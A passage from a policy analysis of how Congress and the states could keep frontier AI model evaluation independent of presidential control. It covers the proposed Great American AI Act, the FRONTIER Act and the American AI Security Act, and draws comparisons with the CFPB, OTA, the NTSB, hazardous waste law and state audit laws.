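The most ambitious proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. It would authorize $100 million a year for the Center for fiscal 2027 through 2029, about ten times what Congress has been appropriating. The Center could hire as many highly paid experts as it could afford, whereas H.R. 9363 would cap them at 15. According to Transformer, the draft would also take the Center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department.

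The Center would also license private auditors, and frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire one. Twice a year, the auditor would check whether the developer was following its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. A developer that refused to give the auditor access to its records, staff and systems would face fines of up to $1 million a day. The Center could demand the full audit reports, which would give it information that companies now share only voluntarily. However, Transformer notes that a developer could legally ignore its auditor's advice.

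All of this would still depend on a director whom the secretary appoints. The draft sets no deadline for the licensing rules, so if the director never wrote them, developers would be required to hire licensed auditors when none existed. In July the audit part of the draft became a separate bill, H.R. 9925, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as focused on the largest developers. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), allows 180 days for the rules and puts a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of licensing. The secretary would appoint that official too, apparently without a Senate vote.

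The June draft gives some power to people the president can't fire. State attorneys general could sue a developer that broke the rules and could sign up to receive the audit reports, though under regulations written by the same federal officials. If the U.S. attorney general sued a developer first, no state could sue it over the same violation while that case lasted. If a state sued first, its case would pause once the U.S. attorney general sued. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore file a weak case of its own and let it drag on.

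Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the Center to the departments of energy, defense or state, because Commerce's mission of promoting growth can conflict with testing for danger. H.R. 9363 would permit a study of a move out of NIST. The Energy Department has the best practical case because it already has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and contractors employ most of the scientists at its national laboratories, so ordinary federal pay caps don't apply to them. The Pentagon would bring military expertise, but it has put its own weapons testing reports behind a login.

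Moving the evaluation body from NIST to the Department of Energy would help if NIST were the obstacle, but it would not remove the president's control. The 2026 order to stop publishing reportedly came from the White House, and the president can dismiss the energy secretary just as he can the commerce secretary.

Congress has gone further for at least one investigator. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents, began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, whose regulators it often had to criticize. In 1974 Congress made it a separate agency. The board publishes its findings and recommends changes but can't order them, so it is a closer match for the Center than a regulator would be. By law, it must send Congress a copy of its budget request when it sends one to the president, so lawmakers can see what it asked for before any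 White House cuts.

Independence from the department has protected the board's reports from transportation secretaries, but it hasn't protected the members from the president. In May 2025 Trump fired the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, although the statute allows removal only for cause, and the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* a year later made such protections much harder to defend. A separate AI evaluation agency would start with the same weakness.

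### Money without a yearly vote

The June draft would let the Center's director charge fees to large developers and licensed auditors. The money would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend it "without further appropriation," so a stopgap law or a hostile appropriations committee couldn't cut it off. But charging fees is optional (the draft uses "may"), and the director would have to write a regulation first, so a director who wanted a small Center could leave the account empty.

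In 2010, Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) outside the annual appropriations process. The Federal Reserve "shall transfer" to the bureau whatever its director decides is "reasonably necessary" for its work, up to a cap. This was meant to stop banks from lobbying appropriators to underfund the bureau, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 7–2 in 2024. In practice, its weakness has been that the director must request the money.

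When Russell Vought took over the bureau in February 2025, he requested no money from the Federal Reserve, saying that the bureau's reserve of more than $700 million was enough. That November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave him a broader argument. The statute funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings," which the office read as profits after interest costs. The Federal Reserve was losing money by that measure, so Vought concluded that there was no money he could request.

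The argument isn't frivolous. Kaplinsky (2026), in *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong*, defends it using the statute's text and the accounting principles that govern the Federal Reserve. He thinks that if the bureau needs more money, it should ask Congress for an appropriation, but Congress had meant to exempt the bureau from that process.

Three district judges have rejected the profits reading: Amy Berman Jackson in Washington in December 2025, Edward Davila in California in March 2026, and Ann Aiken in Oregon on September 25, 2026. Aiken, ruling in a case brought by 22 states and the District of Columbia, pointed out that the Justice Department had subtracted only interest from revenue, while profit calculations also subtract other expenses. She also ruled that the director has a duty to request the money, as National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding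 Statute* explains. Her ruling was the first in the dispute to find a violation of the Constitution, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026).

By then Vought had requested money, under protest, to comply with the earlier orders. Aiken canceled Vought's decisions but issued no order about funding for fiscal 2026, which was about to end. It isn't clear whether an appeal is still pending. Ballard Spahr's *CFPB Surprisingly Appeals Judge Davila’s Funding Decision to the Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported one in May, but according to the National Law Review article, which came out after Aiken's ruling, the bureau was not appealing any of the three decisions. It may have dropped the appeal in between.

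The funding clause partly worked. It was definite enough for judges to enforce, and the plaintiffs could show that they depended on the bureau. But the director still decides how much funding is "reasonably necessary," and Congress had cut the cap on that funding by almost half in July 2025.

Money didn't keep the bureau working either. It still had that reserve when Vought told its staff to stop work, and courts had to block mass firings. Vought has since left, and Mark Paoletta is running the bureau until the Senate decides on Trump's nominee, Bruce Johnson.

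A better design would fund the body without an annual budget request. Congress did this for the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which it created in 2010 to pay for studies comparing medical treatments. A fee on health plans and a standing appropriation go into the institute's trust fund every year. The institute is legally a nonprofit corporation outside the government, and the comptroller general appoints nearly all of its board. An AI institute on this model could keep paying its testers whatever the commerce secretary thought of them. The president would still have some influence over it, because he nominates the comptroller general, and the Senate may soon confirm one of Vought's deputies to that job.

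Fees also make an evaluator depend on the companies it evaluates. The Food and Drug Administration negotiates its drug review fees with the industry every five years, and critics have long complained that this gives drug companies a say in how the agency works. Only a handful of developers would pay the Center's fees, so they could easily coordinate complaints about what its tests cost.

### An evaluator inside Congress

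Congress could also hire its own testers. It had an office for technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 until 1995. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, chose its director and approved its studies. The president had no part in appointing anyone. The office published about 750 reports and papers, on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors.

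In 1984 the office published a paper that tested its independence. The paper, by the physicist Ashton Carter, later a defense secretary, found that a perfect or near-perfect shield against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to serve as a basis for policy. President Reagan had announced the missile defense program a year before. The head of the program asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office had outside experts review it and then refused. An office in the Center's position in June 2026 would have found it much harder to refuse. Secrecy still gave the Pentagon some control, and its classification review delayed the public version of a later report on missile defense for months.

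Congress itself stopped funding the office in 1995, though it never repealed the office's statute. Republicans had won both chambers in 1994 on a promise to shrink the government, and they wanted to start with their own institution. The office cost about $22 million a year. Critics said its studies often took so long that Congress voted before they were ready, and that other offices could do the work. In 2019 the House voted to restart it with $6 million, but the Senate didn't agree.

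An appropriation could therefore revive the office without a new mandate, though a president would still have to sign the spending bill. The old statute forbids the office to operate "laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities" itself, which is a problem for model testing. It is unclear whether rented cloud servers count as a test facility. The office could avoid the question by hiring contractors, or Congress could delete the restriction. The statute is more helpful on access, because it lets the board subpoena witnesses and documents, but nobody has tried to use such a power to obtain an unreleased AI model.

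Congress already has a possible substitute in GAO, which has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019. GAO has a legal right to most agency records, so a committee could ask it to obtain the Center's unpublished assessments and check how the Center produced them. That would cost far less than building a second laboratory. But GAO can be slow, and an agency can decline to meet its auditors, as the White House budget office has done.

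An evaluator inside Congress could advise but couldn't stop a release, because of the Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Bowsher v. Synar*. A 1985 law had set yearly ceilings on the federal deficit. If forecasts showed a deficit above the ceiling, the comptroller general would calculate how much to cut from each program, and the president had to order exactly those cuts. Congress could remove the comptroller general, though only for listed reasons. The Court struck down the arrangement by seven votes to two. In the majority's view, working out what the law required and binding the president to the answer was executing the law, and Congress can't give that job to someone it can remove.

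Suppose Congress barred companies from releasing any model that Congress's own testers score above some level on a hacking test. The testers' role would be roughly that of the comptroller general under the 1985 act, because their judgment would decide what the law required of someone else. They could lawfully report the score and recommend a delay. The 1985 act had a fallback for this problem. If the courts struck down the comptroller general's role, Congress would vote on the cuts itself, in a joint resolution for the president to sign. Congress could vote on a dangerous model in the same way, but it would need the signature of the president who didn't want the testing.

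A majority loyal to the president could also quiet a congressional evaluator by cutting its budget. In 2025, while GAO was finding that the administration had withheld money illegally, House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half. The final law kept the budget level. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment within a year of a change in the majority, even though the office's board was split evenly between the parties.

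### Consequences that follow from inaction

Every design so far needs some official to act. Congress can also write a law so that something happens if nobody does.

Congress did this in 1984 with hazardous waste. Members of both parties distrusted the Environmental Protection Agency, whose head had resigned the year before in a scandal over its program for cleaning up toxic waste sites. They wanted companies to treat dangerous waste before burying it, and they expected the agency to be slow in writing treatment standards. So they set a series of deadlines, the last on May 8, 1990. Under a clause of the kind lawyers call a "hammer," nobody could put a listed waste in a landfill at all if the agency had no standard for it by that date.

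The hammer gave industry a reason to want the rules. Chemical companies that would normally have welcomed delay now stood to lose their landfills, so they pressed the agency to finish. The agency issued its last major set of standards on the day of the deadline. The work was somewhat rushed, and in 1992 a federal appeals court threw out parts of it. But no one had to sue to make the ban take effect or ask a judge to decide how much delay was reasonable.

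The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, 2026, by Reps. Josh Gottheimer (D-N.J.) and Mike Lawler (R-N.Y.), would work in nearly the opposite way. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly another 30, to look for abilities that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but if the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release it anyway.

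This gives an executive that wants the reviews the power to hold back a model, which is stronger than anything in H.R. 9363. But an unwilling executive can avoid them by doing nothing for 60 days. The bill also tells the Commerce Department to write the regulations, so an unwilling secretary might be able to stall the system before the first review.

Congress has tried a default in favor of release before. Under the drug law of 1938, a manufacturer could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She doubted the safety data and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress changed the law to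 require the agency's approval before a drug could be sold. The old rule worked in this case because a determined official got around the deadline, and an agency whose leaders wanted no review would have been unlikely to encourage her.

The table compares these defaults with two that Congress could adopt.

| Rule | If the government misses its deadline | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Drug law of 1938 | The manufacturer may sell the drug | The manufacturer |
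| Hazardous waste law of 1984 | Companies may not bury the waste | Nobody in the industry; opponents of landfills |
| American AI Security Act | The developer may release the model | The developer, and an executive that opposes testing |
| Hypothetical: no release without a federal review | The model stays unreleased | The developer's rivals, and an executive that wants to punish the developer |
| Hypothetical: an outside test replaces the late review | The developer may release the model after the outside test | Neither side gains much |

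The fourth rule would be dangerous for AI, even though it looks like the natural hammer, because an administration feuding with Anthropic could block the company's next model by not testing it. The landfill ban applied to a whole industry, so the agency couldn't easily use it against one company, but a model review concerns a single developer at a time. That makes Gottheimer and Lawler's default easier to defend. It protects developers from a president who would delay testing to hurt them, but it also lets a president who opposes testing avoid it.

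The fifth rule would avoid both problems if good outside testers existed, which Gottheimer doubts. He said at a Washington event in November that outside organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government's reviews.

### Auditors under state law

States can require testing that the federal executive doesn't run. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. California has created a registry of AI auditors, which makes it easier to check who an auditor is but doesn't by itself oblige a developer to hire one.

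Under a state audit law, the president can't fire the auditors or withhold their budget, because developers that want to do business in the state must hire and pay them. In 2026 the White House persuaded at least one developer to keep a new model from Britain's institute for several weeks, but Britain had no law requiring access. A developer that refused an audit required by Illinois law would risk a state penalty, which would make it harder to agree to a quiet request from Washington.

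The familiar weakness of private auditing is that the company chooses and pays its own auditor. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, the year before the energy company collapsed, and more than half of that was for work other than the audit. The FRONTIER Act would bar an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other. This would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor would still want the developer to hire it again the next year.

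Audits also differ from the Center's work because an auditor might only check that a company tested its model as promised, without running its own tests. And Z.ai or Moonshot AI could publish a model for anyone to download without hiring an auditor in Illinois, so the Center's reports on Chinese models would have no obvious state replacement.

Classified information is a harder problem. To judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon, a tester may need to know which steps governments consider most difficult, and much of that is secret. The federal executive decides who gets a security clearance, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have mostly refused to review those decisions. A state can't grant clearances or make the NSA share what it knows. State auditors could still examine a company's defenses against theft, its record of incidents and most of its coding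 tests without classified information.

The federal government can also override state law, though the president can't do this alone. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, but the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress. Congress can remove that doubt by passing an act that expressly overrides state laws. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could block all three frontier laws, and Trahan's office told Saxena that the federal system would take them over. The draft spares state rules on what happens after a model's release, so Illinois might argue that some of its audits could continue.

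The sponsors reasonably argue for one national rule, since developers would otherwise face a different audit in each state, but the draft would replace auditors the president can't control with auditors his appointees license. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The House Democrats' commission on AI also rejected the draft, and Transformer reports that the block on state laws "all but killed" its chances in this Congress.

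Congress could still pass a later version. If it enacted the same three-year block in early 2027, the block would last until early 2030, and Illinois might be unable to enforce its audits for their first two years. The federal audits would be due within a year of enactment, but only if the commerce secretary's appointees had licensed an auditor.
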